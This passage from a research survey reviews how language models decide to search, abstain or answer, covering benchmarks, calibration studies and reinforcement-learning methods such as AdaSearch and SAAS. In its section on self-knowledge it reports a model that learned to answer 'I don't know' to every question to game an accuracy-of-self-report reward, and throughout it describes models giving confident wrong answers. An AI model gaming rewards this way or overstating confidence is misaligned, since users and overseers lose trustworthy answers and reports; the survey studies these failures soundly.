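Researchers can measure how well a model's choices fit its knowledge without examining its hidden states, so they can also test commercial systems that keep those states private. A system can search at the right moment and still give a wrong answer with too much confidence. These tests therefore need separate measures for the decision to search, the decision to abstain and confidence in the final answer.

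### Later news and common knowledge

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave 400 multiple-choice questions to five commercial models, each with its own vendor's search tool. Half the questions asked about facts from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training as far as the researchers knew. The other half asked about common knowledge, which every model got right at least 98.5% of the time without searching. Every question included "not enough information" as a fifth option, so the models could always abstain.

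Two scores, each from −1 to 1, summarise the results. The Net Awareness Score covers the news questions, such as which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025 (gold). A model that searches gets 1 if it answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A model that doesn't search gets −1 if it abstains or answers wrongly. If it answers correctly, it gets 0, or −1 if a judging model finds that its stated reason doesn't match a reference explanation.

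The Knowledge Integrity Score covers common knowledge, such as which agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. A model gets 1 for answering "the Arms Trade Treaty" with a suitable reason and no search, −1 for searching or abstaining, and 0 for anything else. Both scores are averages, each taken over all questions of its type.

The table shows what four of the models did, as percentages of valid runs. All columns except the last are for the news questions.

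| Model | Searched, right | Searched, wrong or abstained | No search, right | No search, abstained | No search, wrong | Searched on common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77.0 | 14.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 77.5 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small | 19.9 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 47.1 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19.1 | 44.8 | 6.7 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 11.0 |

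GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Their awareness scores were 0.72 and 0.73, and their integrity scores were 0.79 and 0.76. Most of the shortfall in integrity came from the judge's opinion of the models' reasons, and without the judge the scores were 0.98 and 0.97. Pathirage and Srijomkwan did not check the judge against human ratings, so the search rates are more informative than the integrity scores.

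Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions. When it searched, it was right 38 times out of 39. It abstained on 47% of the news questions without searching, about as often as when it had no search tool (43%). The researchers suggest that it may detect that it lacks an answer but fail to search for one, although it could simply abstain readily.

Mistral's awareness score of −0.51 depends heavily on treating an abstention as no better than a wrong answer. If abstentions scored 0, its score would rise to about −0.04. Under the cost rule, abstentions and wrong answers differ widely when a wrong answer does a lot of harm.

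The comparison between models is less reliable than it looks in the table, because the models did not all receive the same instructions. Most were told to search only for current information or for obscure facts they didn't know. GPT-5 mini's prompt left out that instruction, and Grok's contained a stray one about invoices.

The researchers also had trouble detecting searches. Their test for whether Gemini 2.5 Flash had searched always returned "yes", so they excluded the model from comparisons. Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to search on 64% of the news questions but then abstained on most of those. Some of its reasons for abstaining mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, which suggests that the search results had not reached the final answer. Because each model answered each question only once per condition, the results don't show how much a model's choices vary from run to run.

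### Time words and other clues

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast were selective partly because of how the questions were worded. About 58% of the news questions contained a time word such as "recent", "latest" or "2025", compared with one of the 200 common-knowledge questions. The two models searched on 98% to 99% of news questions with a time word and 77% to 82% of those without one. Their awareness scores fell from 0.83 to 0.85 with a time word to 0.57 and 0.58 without one. Mistral's search rate on news questions fell from 34% to 2% when there was no time word.

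Time words can't fully explain the searching, because GPT-5 mini and Grok still searched far more on news questions without them than on common-knowledge questions. However, the researchers' list of time words was short. A question about when Monster Beverage's share price had peaked "in the past year", with only 2025 dates as possible answers, counted as having no time word. Exact prices and minor company news also suggest that a question needs a search, whichever model is answering.

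Neither half of the test included questions about obscure facts from before the models' training. Such questions would show whether a model searches because it lacks the answer or because the question sounds like news. The news questions were also easier to guess than intended. Without a search tool, models that chose to answer them were right 69% to 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some searches that the test counts as necessary were therefore not strictly needed.

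Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested the same version of GPT-5 mini on harder questions about facts from before its training cutoff. In results from August 2026, it searched on 607 of 783 questions (78%). All 783 mentioned a date or another time reference, which may have encouraged searching. But the model also had good reason to search, because it got only 52% of the questions right on its own.

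Based on Kale's figures, GPT-5 mini searched on about 97% of the questions it got wrong without searching and 60% of those it got right. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were about 95% and 75%. Both models rarely missed a search they needed but made many unnecessary ones. These rates can't be calculated for the two larger models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, because Kale's counts for them conflict with their reported accuracy.

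Kale also rewrote 288 questions to ask about the present, such as who runs a company now. The answers to these questions had changed since training. The four models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of them and got 61% to 71% right. GPT-5 skipped the search on about 8% of the questions and got 29% wrong, so most of its errors came after it had correctly decided to search. When Kale gave each model a summary of the top two Google results, accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. Improving how these models search would therefore help them more than improving how they decide when to search.

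### Need, benefit and cost

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu and colleagues measure need and benefit separately, because a model can need a search and still gain nothing from it. A model needs a tool if its unaided answer is wrong or, for longer answers, if less than about 90% of its factual claims are correct. The benefit is the change in its score when it has to use the tool. They compare both measures with the model's own view. To learn whether it sees a need, they ask the model whether it needs help, without describing any particular tool. They treat a decision to call the tool as a sign that the model expects a benefit.

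The study tested seven models on three sets of questions with web search and three sets of arithmetic problems with a calculator. The table shows GPT-5.5's scores on five of the six sets. The figures in brackets are the share of questions on which it used the tool. The last column shows the score if the better result for each question is chosen in hindsight.

| Task | Never uses tool | Always uses tool | Decides for itself | Best in hindsight |
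|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing names from chat logs | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| Real user questions | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 (32%) | 0.94 (40%) |
| Short factual questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
| Word problems with large numbers | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 (29%) | 0.76 (4%) |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (66%) | 1.00 (1%) |

On the first task, GPT-5.5 searched nearly as often as would have been best, yet it scored no better than if it had never searched. This suggests the problem was which questions it chose to search, rather than how often it searched. On the short factual questions, searching every time made the model less accurate. On multiplication, it used the calculator for about two-thirds of the problems, although it could do 99% of them alone. Most of those calls were unnecessary, but they did little harm because the calculator was free and exact.

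Some of the open models almost always or almost never searched. When describing names, Mistral Small 3.1 never searched and scored 0.70, although searching every time would have raised its score to 0.83. Llama 3.2 3B always searched.

In one case, searching made an answer worse by changing what the question seemed to mean. When asked about "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B described the colour, and every claim was correct. A search returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and a women's team in New Jersey. The model then wrote about the clubs, and only 58% of its claims were correct.

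Models' self-reported need for help poorly matched their actual need, and it changed noticeably with the wording of the question. How closely these reports matched behaviour also varied. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had reported needing help, but GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it didn't. Most models also exceeded their budget, even when the prompt stated the price of a call and how many calls they had left.

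Benefit is harder to predict than need because it also depends on what the search will return. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the open models' hidden states to predict both. On the task of describing names, AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.80 for need and from 0.56 to 0.69 for benefit.

### Why searching can make models abstain less

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rested on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others lacked necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The researchers paired these with answerable questions similar in subject and length. They tested nine models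 with and without a Wikipedia search tool.

On average, searching raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. If a right answer and a right abstention count equally, searching helps overall as long as fewer than about two-thirds of the questions are unanswerable.

The average drop in abstention comes largely from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. The harm seems real but is usually small. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

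Xie and colleagues suggest that searching has this effect because people mostly write documents about what they know and rarely record that something is unknown. A search for the number of eggs tigers lay will return plenty about how tigers reproduce, which a model can use to build an answer. If a search finds no answer, the model may search again instead of challenging the question. Searching therefore increases accessibility whether or not a right answer exists.

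The documents the models retrieved are consistent with this explanation. Six models correctly abstained on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when every relevant document seemed to support an answer, but on 89% to 99% when every relevant document suggested that the question had no answer. But questions for which searches return such documents may also be more obviously unanswerable. Adding ten artificial documents of this kind for each question raised abstention only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search tool ranked them too low for the models to see.

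Changing the prompt worked better. When the researchers told models that abstaining was acceptable, correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and examples of good abstentions raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points in both cases. The models could evidently recognise more unanswerable questions than they usually abstained on.

GPT-4o-mini abstained less on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones in the same conversation, but not after a series of unanswerable ones. This suggests that answering several questions in a row can make a model more likely to answer the next one.

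Xie and colleagues also measured how many searches were unnecessary. For each question that a model handled correctly, they removed its searches one at a time, starting with the last, and found the smallest number that still gave a correct result. Six models made 0.62 searches per question on average when 0.36 would have been enough. The researchers report this as 70.5% too many, but it is about one extra search for every four questions. The measure relies on hindsight, since a model can't be sure after one search that its answer is already right.

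Allowing more searches soon stopped helping. The combined accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on both kinds of question rose from 57.4% with no searches to 60.9% with a limit of three, but was 60.1% with a limit of 19. Between no searches and a limit of 19, correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, while the computation used for each correct response rose more than twelvefold.

### Abstention in frontier models

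Tests without search show how well a model recognises that it can't answer from stored knowledge. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

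These scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 33. The current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions don't explain the rise.

Models with similar net scores can behave very differently. The table separates right answers, wrong answers and the rest, using accuracy, net score and hallucination rate from Artificial Analysis. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from an April 2026 edition published by Artificial Analysis.

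| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but more than four times as many wrong ones. Fable scores higher if L, the relative harm of a wrong answer, is below about 0.5, and Gemini scores higher if L is above that. With L = 3, as in the earlier worked example, Gemini would average about 0.45 per question and Fable about 0.02.

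The hallucination rate alone is a poor measure of what a model knows, because a model can achieve a very low rate by declining to answer almost everything. In a September 2026 edition from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than the older Mythos 5 on factual questions without tools. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

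These figures don't show when the same models would search. If Gemini 4 Carbon searched on exactly the questions it would otherwise decline to answer, it would miss few necessary searches. But Mistral Small often declined to answer without searching, even when it had a search tool, so a high abstention rate doesn't guarantee good decisions about when to search.

### Confidence after a search

Several studies suggest that searching makes models overconfident in their answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with tools, and after reinforcement learning to use them. They looked only at questions it got wrong in all three settings. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 88% without search to 90% with it and 95% after training. On a second set, it rose from 86% to 91%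 and then 97%.

Unlike search, a tool for running code lowered confidence in wrong answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the average fell from 97% without the tool to 91% with it and 89% after training. Xuan and colleagues think that code gives clear feedback when something fails, while search results are noisy and can seem to support a wrong answer. This is plausible, but they tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the type of question could also matter. Training also accounts for at least about half of the rise in confidence with search.

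Kale asked four commercial models for their confidence on the 783 older questions. Expected calibration error was higher with search for all four:

| Model | ECE without search | ECE with search | Wrong answers with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.10 | 0.27 | 15.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 25.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 13.2% |

These figures don't support Kale's conclusion that search makes the models systematically overconfident. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, overconfidence can therefore account for at most 0.093 of the 0.17 ECE. At least 0.077 must come from underconfidence, unless Kale calculated ECE on a different set of answers. The results suggest that calibration got worse with search, but not that overconfidence was the only reason.

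Overconfidence is clearer on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are very hard to find online. *BrowseConf* (2025) reports that when web-browsing models stated 90% to 94% confidence, the best of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, was right only 53% of the time. But higher confidence still went with higher accuracy, which was close to zero when confidence was below 70% and more than twice the overall average when it was above 95%. A system could therefore use low confidence as a reason to search again, even though the stated percentages are far too high. The paper didn't compare these results with results without search, so they don't show that searching caused the overconfidence.

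A model's confidence after a search also doesn't show whether it should have searched. A model is right to search for this week's gold price, even if it then reads an old page and reports the wrong figure with 95% confidence.

### What counts as a needed search

Published rates of missed and needless searches depend on what each study counts as needed:

| Study | When a search counts as needed | Same for every model? |
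|---|---|---|
| Pathirage and Srijomkwan | The question is about news published after training | Yes |
| Kale | The answer has changed since training | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | The model's unaided answer is wrong or contains too many errors | No |
| Xie and colleagues | The model could not have reached the same correct result with fewer searches | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | The model fails at least one of ten unaided attempts | No |

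The choice of standard can greatly change the result. GPT-5 mini made 607 searches on Kale's 783 older questions. By date, all of these searches were needless (78% of the questions), because the facts were from before the model's training cutoff. By the model's unaided results, only the 244 searches on questions it got right alone were needless (31%), and it missed about 10 searches that it needed. By benefit, 361 were needless (46%), because only 246 turned a wrong answer into a right one. Cheng and colleagues' ten-attempt standard would probably count some of the 244 as needed, since the model may have got those answers right by luck, but it would also add to the 10 missed searches.

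## Training models to seek help when they need it

Even good commercial models search when they don't need to, and some abstain when they should search. Developers can override the model with an outside rule for when to search, or train it to choose better. The methods differ mainly in the signal they use, which ranges from how famous a name is to the model's own record of right and wrong answers.

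### Triggers that ignore the model

The simplest way to trigger a search is to use the popularity of a question's subject as a measure of familiarity. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues proposed searching only when that popularity falls below a threshold. *When to Retrieve* (2024) repeats their method with Llama-2 7B on PopQA. The best threshold was so high that the system searched on 99.86% of questions. In the original tests with one search method, only OpenAI's davinci-003 searched on fewer than 80%. A rule that almost always searches makes hardly any use of popularity, so these results don't show whether popularity is a good signal.

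In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. They trained classifiers that used 27 features, such as the type of question and page views for the names in it, to predict when a search was needed. None of these features required a call to the model when the question arrived. They compared the classifiers with triggers based on the model's uncertainty, including one that samples several answers and measures how much they disagree. The table shows accuracy on four of the datasets, with the share of questions searched in brackets.

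| Trigger | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 63.6% | 44.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| Always search | 61.0% | 49.6% | 41.0% | 37.4% |
| Popularity | 63.2% (15%) | 49.8% (92%) | 41.0% (94%) | 35.6% (84%) |
| Disagreement among answers | 64.0% (26%) | 51.2% (81%) | 41.0% (91%) | 38.4% (98%) |
| Best in hindsight | 73.6% (36%) | 60.8% (55%) | 46.0% (71%) | 50.0% (68%) |

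The popularity trigger took less computation than disagreement and did almost as well, largely because neither was good at picking out the individual questions where searching would help. The popularity trigger barely beat a fixed policy on any dataset. It had mostly learned whether searching usually helps on each dataset, so it rarely searched on TriviaQA, where searching lowers accuracy, and nearly always searched on the others. Disagreement did little better. Its largest gain over the best fixed policy was 1.6 percentage points, or eight questions out of 500, while perfect choices would have gained between 5 and 13 points. The similar results are therefore only weak evidence that the two triggers detect the same thing, or that a model's uncertainty is mostly a measure of how familiar the question is.

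Marina and colleagues also trained classifiers on all the features together. On TriviaQA, the five most useful features were all measures of uncertainty, which suggests that uncertainty provides information that popularity doesn't. On multi-step questions, the type of question and the relevance of the retrieved text mattered more.

### Triggers from the model's own uncertainty

A search trigger can lead to accurate answers even if it is poor at detecting what the model knows. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) measured answer accuracy and knowledge detection separately for 35 methods, using the same model and datasets. One method, DRAGIN, searches when the model is unsure of an important word as it writes. It had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, 66.6%, with about two searches per question, but it was poor at predicting whether the model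 could answer alone. Its accuracy may come from searching more often and writing better queries.

SeaKR, which compares the model's hidden states across several attempts, predicted success well on single-step questions but less well on multi-step questions. It needed about 15 model calls for each single-step question. Simple measures of uncertainty, such as how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words, predicted success about as well as any method and needed at most two calls.

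*Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) introduces MeCo, which computes a score from the model's hidden states and uses a threshold to decide whether to call a tool. Like the probes that Cheng and colleagues used to control calls, it can work without changing the model's weights. Both before and after fine-tuning, MeCo decided correctly more often than a method based on the model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether it needed a tool. The fine-tuned models generalised poorly to new kinds of test. One of the two benchmarks, MetaTool, uses the same labels for every model, so a high score there may only show that MeCo recognises types of request, as the probes in *ASA* may have done.

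### Why rewarding right answers leads to constant searching

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model attempts each question several times, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that earned the most. Search-R1, a common starting point for this work, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This sets both L (the harm of a wrong answer) and c (the cost of help) in the cost rule to zero, so the model should search whenever searching makes a right answer any more likely.

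The training also does not discourage needless searches. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares the reward for each attempt with the average reward for the same question. If the model answers a question correctly both with and without searching, every attempt earns a reward of 1, so training favours neither approach. If it answers correctly only when it searches, training favours searching. Training therefore pushes the model only towards searching, and the habit can spread to questions the model could have answered alone.

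Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, found that under this kind of reward, the model had almost stopped attempting questions without searching by the 50th training step. But the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

Penalizing each search is the obvious way to discourage unnecessary ones, but it can lower accuracy or make training collapse. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward of 1 − 0.05 × (number of searches) for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 0.77 searches, compared with 1.64 under Search-R1, but its accuracy fell from 38.1% to 33.2%. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, a fixed penalty caused training to collapse at around step 250.

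A penalty this small shouldn't discourage useful searches. If one search raises the chance of a right answer from 10% to 60%, the expected reward still rises from 0.10 to 0.57. The damage may come from how GRPO scales rewards. It subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at an easy question are all right but use 0, 1, 1 and 2 searches. Their rewards are 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, which become about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If two attempts at another question are right and two are wrong, with no searches, the scaled rewards are only +1 and −1. A tiny penalty can therefore discourage searching as strongly as GRPO discourages wrong answers, and this could carry over to questions where the model needs help.

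### Learning to answer before learning to choose

AdaSearch avoids charging for searches by training the model to answer and to choose in separate stages:

- The model first practises answering questions under two prompts, one that allows searching and one that doesn't. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.
- The researchers then sample several answers from this trained model without search. If at least half are right, they label the question as one the model can answer alone.
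- The model learns to reason about whether its knowledge is sufficient and then say yes or no. It earns 1 for matching the label.

In use, the model makes this choice first, then answers under the matching prompt without seeing its earlier reasoning.

Lin and colleagues judge the choices with a search-decision F1 score. They treat "search not needed" as the positive class, so a true positive is a question that the model answers alone and could get right. Precision is the share of its decisions to answer alone that are justified, and recall is the share of questions it could answer alone on which it does so. The score is

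F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table shows the confusion matrix for two versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained only on right answers. The matrix counts each combination of need and choice, and the figures are averages over seven datasets.

| Training | Answered alone, could | Answered alone, couldn't | Searched, needed to | Searched, didn't need to | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
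| With search (Search-R1) | 0% | 0% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 39.4% |
| Without search | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0% | 0% | 27.6% |

Search-R1 scores 0 because it never answers without searching. For the model without search, the formula gives about 0.43 on these totals, but the paper lists 0.276, which is the precision. The paper's other results for models that never search have the same problem, so AdaSearch's advantage over them is smaller than it appears.

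F1 also doesn't account for how much harm each error does. When wrong answers are very harmful, the three hypothetical assistants in the first section get higher F1 scores the larger their losses are. C, which searched too rarely, has a loss of 80 and an F1 of 0.83. A has a loss of 44 and an F1 of 0.78, and B has a loss of 20 and an F1 of 0.74.

The next table compares training methods for Qwen2.5-3B. "Reward for matching the label" adds a bonus for searching only on questions that the model couldn't answer before training.

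| Method | Accuracy | Decision F1 | Precision | Recall | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 0.1% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 1.64 |
| Charge per search | 33.2% | 47.3% | 36.1% | 76.8% | 0.77 |
| Reward for matching the label | 34.1% | 51.3% | 42.0% | 70.3% | 1.00 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0% | 45.1% | 68.8% | 1.08 |

AdaSearch made 34% fewer searches than Search-R1 but was 2.1 points less accurate. It also had the highest balanced accuracy, at 76%, compared with 70% with a penalty for each search. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to questions that need a search and those that don't, so AdaSearch's better F1 isn't just a result of searching less.

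Its precision is still low. When the model chose to answer alone, it could give the right answer only 45% of the time on average. Strict marking, which rejects correct answers that are worded slightly differently, probably accounts for some of this. Raising the threshold for labelling training questions from 0.5 to 0.9 increased precision to 56% but cut recall to 41%, and accuracy rose only to 36.8%. Choosing a threshold therefore involves an assumption about how serious errors are. A threshold of 0.5 is too low for a user who needs the model to search whenever its chance of being right is below 0.8.

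Training models to reason before choosing seems to help. When Lin and colleagues instead trained them to answer only "yes" or "no" by imitating the labels, decision F1 fell from 54.0% to 51.1% for Qwen and from 60.6% to 55.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. Both the training method and the reasoning changed, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

### Following the model's changing ability

A label can become outdated as the model learns. SAAS therefore tests the model's ability again throughout training. For each question, the model makes four attempts without search and four with it, and the results determine the label:

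- **No search needed:** at least two of the attempts without search are right.
- **Search needed:** none of the attempts without search is right, but at least one with search is.
- **Undetermined:** anything else.

The total reward for an attempt is

R = A + S,

where A measures how closely the words of the answer match the correct one, from 0 to 1. S is zero unless the answer is fully correct. For a fully correct answer that used N searches, S is:

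- −0.05N if no search was needed
- −0.05 × max(0, N − N_min) if a search was needed, where N_min is the fewest searches in any correct attempt
- 0 if the label is undetermined

For example, a model might correctly name the composer of *Aida* in three of four attempts without search. Searching is then unnecessary, so a correct answer earns 1.00 with no searches and 0.90 with two. If the model never names the librettist of an obscure opera without search, but succeeds once after two searches and once after four, N_min is 2. The attempt with two searches earns 1.00, and the one with four earns 0.90. A wrong guess that shares no words with the answer earns 0, however few searches the model made.

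Tang and colleagues use only A at first and add S once validation accuracy stops improving, so that the model learns to search before it learns to hold back. The table compares SAAS with training on answer quality alone. Among questions answerable without search, needless searching is the share on which the model searched anyway.

| Model | Accuracy, answer reward → SAAS | Searches per question | Needless searching |
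|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% → 45.8% | 2.26 → 1.13 | 100% → 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% → 48.7% | 2.94 → 0.97 | 100% → 45.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% → 52.8% | 2.21 → 1.25 | 100% → 47.5% |

SAAS cut searches by 43% to 67% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points, but the models still searched on about half of the questions they could answer alone. The paper's measures of over-searching don't count missed searches. Qwen2.5-7B probably skipped some searches it needed on three datasets of multi-step questions, where its accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 points.

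Keeping the labels up to date seems to matter. When the researchers used labels from the untrained model throughout, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 42.8%, three points lower than with updated labels. However, Lin and colleagues found that updating AdaSearch's labels continuously gave slightly worse results than setting them once, after the model had learned to answer. The labels may only need to reflect the trained model's abilities, not every change during training.

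### Four knowledge situations

AdaSearch and SAAS give "I don't know" essentially the same reward as a wrong answer, which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe in benchmarks. On a set of questions that nobody can answer, AdaSearch chose to search every time. Lin and colleagues count this as correct because the model lacks the answer, but searching can't supply it either.

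Feng, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KbSD*, include abstention by combining the model's knowledge with the quality of what a search returns. They count a model as knowing an answer if at least 60% of its attempts without search are right, and a search as useful if its quality score is at least 0.5. This gives four situations, each with its own target behaviour:

| | Search results useful | Search results poor |
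|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the answer** | Combine both sources | Rely on stored knowledge |
| **Model doesn't know** | Rely on the search results | Abstain |

A reward at the end of an attempt shows the model whether it did well, but not how it should have reasoned. KbSD therefore uses a copy of the model as a teacher, whose prompt includes a hint describing the situation and the required behaviour. The original model sees only the question and learns to reproduce the teacher's reasoning token by token. Training also rewards correct answers and the target behaviour, and penalises abstaining on questions that the model could answer from either source.

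The method also varies how the model imitates the teacher. When both sources are reliable, training concentrates on the teacher's most likely reasoning, because there is usually one clear way to combine the sources. When the model should abstain, training covers a wider range of the teacher's responses. In the two cases where only one source is reliable, training mixes these approaches.

Feng and colleagues measure an "unreliability rate", defined as 1 − (answer score + abstention rate). Averaged across nine benchmarks, the rate with KbSD was 47.6% for Qwen2.5-3B and 41.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 64.3% and 58.0% with an earlier method that used the same four situations. Most of the gain came from imitating the teacher. On five of the benchmarks, the 3B model's rate was 46.5% with the full method and 49.1% when it always learned to cover the full range of the teacher's responses.

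These results are hard to interpret because the measure, like Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate, favours models that abstain often. A model that answers 50% of questions correctly and abstains on 10% has a rate of 40%, while one that answers 10% correctly and abstains on 65% has a rate of 25%. The researchers report more abstention on harder benchmarks, which is encouraging, but separate figures for correct answers and justified abstentions would be more convincing.

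KbSD also teaches a model more about which source to trust than about when to search, because the quality of the results is known only after a search. In one of the paper's examples, a question mentions a submarine depot ship operated by the Royal Australian Navy and asks which organisation the submarine HMAS AE1 belonged to. The model searched ten times before giving the right answer, the Royal Australian Navy.

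### Training self-knowledge directly

Another approach is to train the model's judgement of its own knowledge, which could then guide many kinds of decisions. Park and colleagues do this with a method called ESMA. They make many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. Each copy answers a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, says whether it knows the answer. The researchers then shift the original weights towards those of the copies with the highest rewards, and repeat.

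| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 2 | 1 |
| **Wrong answer** | 0 | 1 |

If the model's chance of being right is p, claiming to know the answer earns an average reward of 2p, while claiming not to know earns 1 whether or not the model is right. The model should therefore claim to know only when p is above 0.5. Rewarding right answers is essential because, when the researchers rewarded only accurate self-reports, one model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question, which made it easy to report accurately that it would fail.

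They measure discrimination with d′, the difference between two rates after converting each to a position on the standard normal curve:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F).

H is how often the model reports that it knows the answer when its answer is right, F is how often it does so when its answer is wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. If H is 80% and F is 50%, d′ is 0.84. A d′ of 0 means the reports don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The table shows d′ before and after training on TriviaQA, with no further training for the other two datasets.

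| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.19 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.29 → 1.02 | 0.34 → 0.84 | 0.19 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 → 0.94 | 0.53 → 0.68 | 0.50 → 0.65 |

The improvement carried over to both datasets but was smaller there. The 1.5B model also improved in Chinese, Korean and Spanish after training only in English, with gains in d′ of 0.14 to 0.21. The models therefore probably did not just learn the quirks of TriviaQA. But a signal of how famous a subject is could also transfer. The trained models' AUROC on TriviaQA was about 0.75, which is within the range that Seo and colleagues' text encoder reached on other datasets.

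Park and colleagues tested whether the judgement depends on familiarity by teaching the 1.5B model half of the questions and answers in a set about fictional events. They then trained it on TriviaQA to judge whether it knew an answer. On the fictional questions, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although the model had not been trained to judge whether it knew those answers. This is good evidence that the skill extends to newly learned facts.

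The experiments don't rule out cue familiarity, however. The model had seen the questions whose answers it learned, but apparently not the others, so familiarity with a question reliably indicated whether it knew the answer. Showing the model the other questions equally often, without answers, would remove this clue. The model also had no tools in these experiments, so they don't show whether better self-reports lead to better decisions about searching.

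### Learning what to decline

A model trained to abstain may learn to decline certain kinds of questions rather than the ones it can't answer. In 2024, Kang and colleagues argued that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in their training data did. A model tends to make up an answer if those examples gave confident answers, and to abstain if they said "I don't know". Training on "I don't know" examples can therefore reduce false answers, but it makes abstention depend on how unfamiliar a question is.

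Park and colleagues found that abstention can improve while self-knowledge worsens. They tested R-Tuning, which trains a model to answer questions within its estimated knowledge and decline the rest, on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Average precision, the measure R-Tuning is meant to improve, rose from 15% to 93%. But d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, so the model became slightly more likely to claim knowledge when it was wrong than when it was right. Agreement between its claims and its results still rose from 60% to 78%, because its accuracy fell to 21%. A model with that accuracy could reach 79% agreement by always saying it didn't know. R-Tuning doesn't train the separate yes/no question used to calculate d′, which may explain part of the decline.

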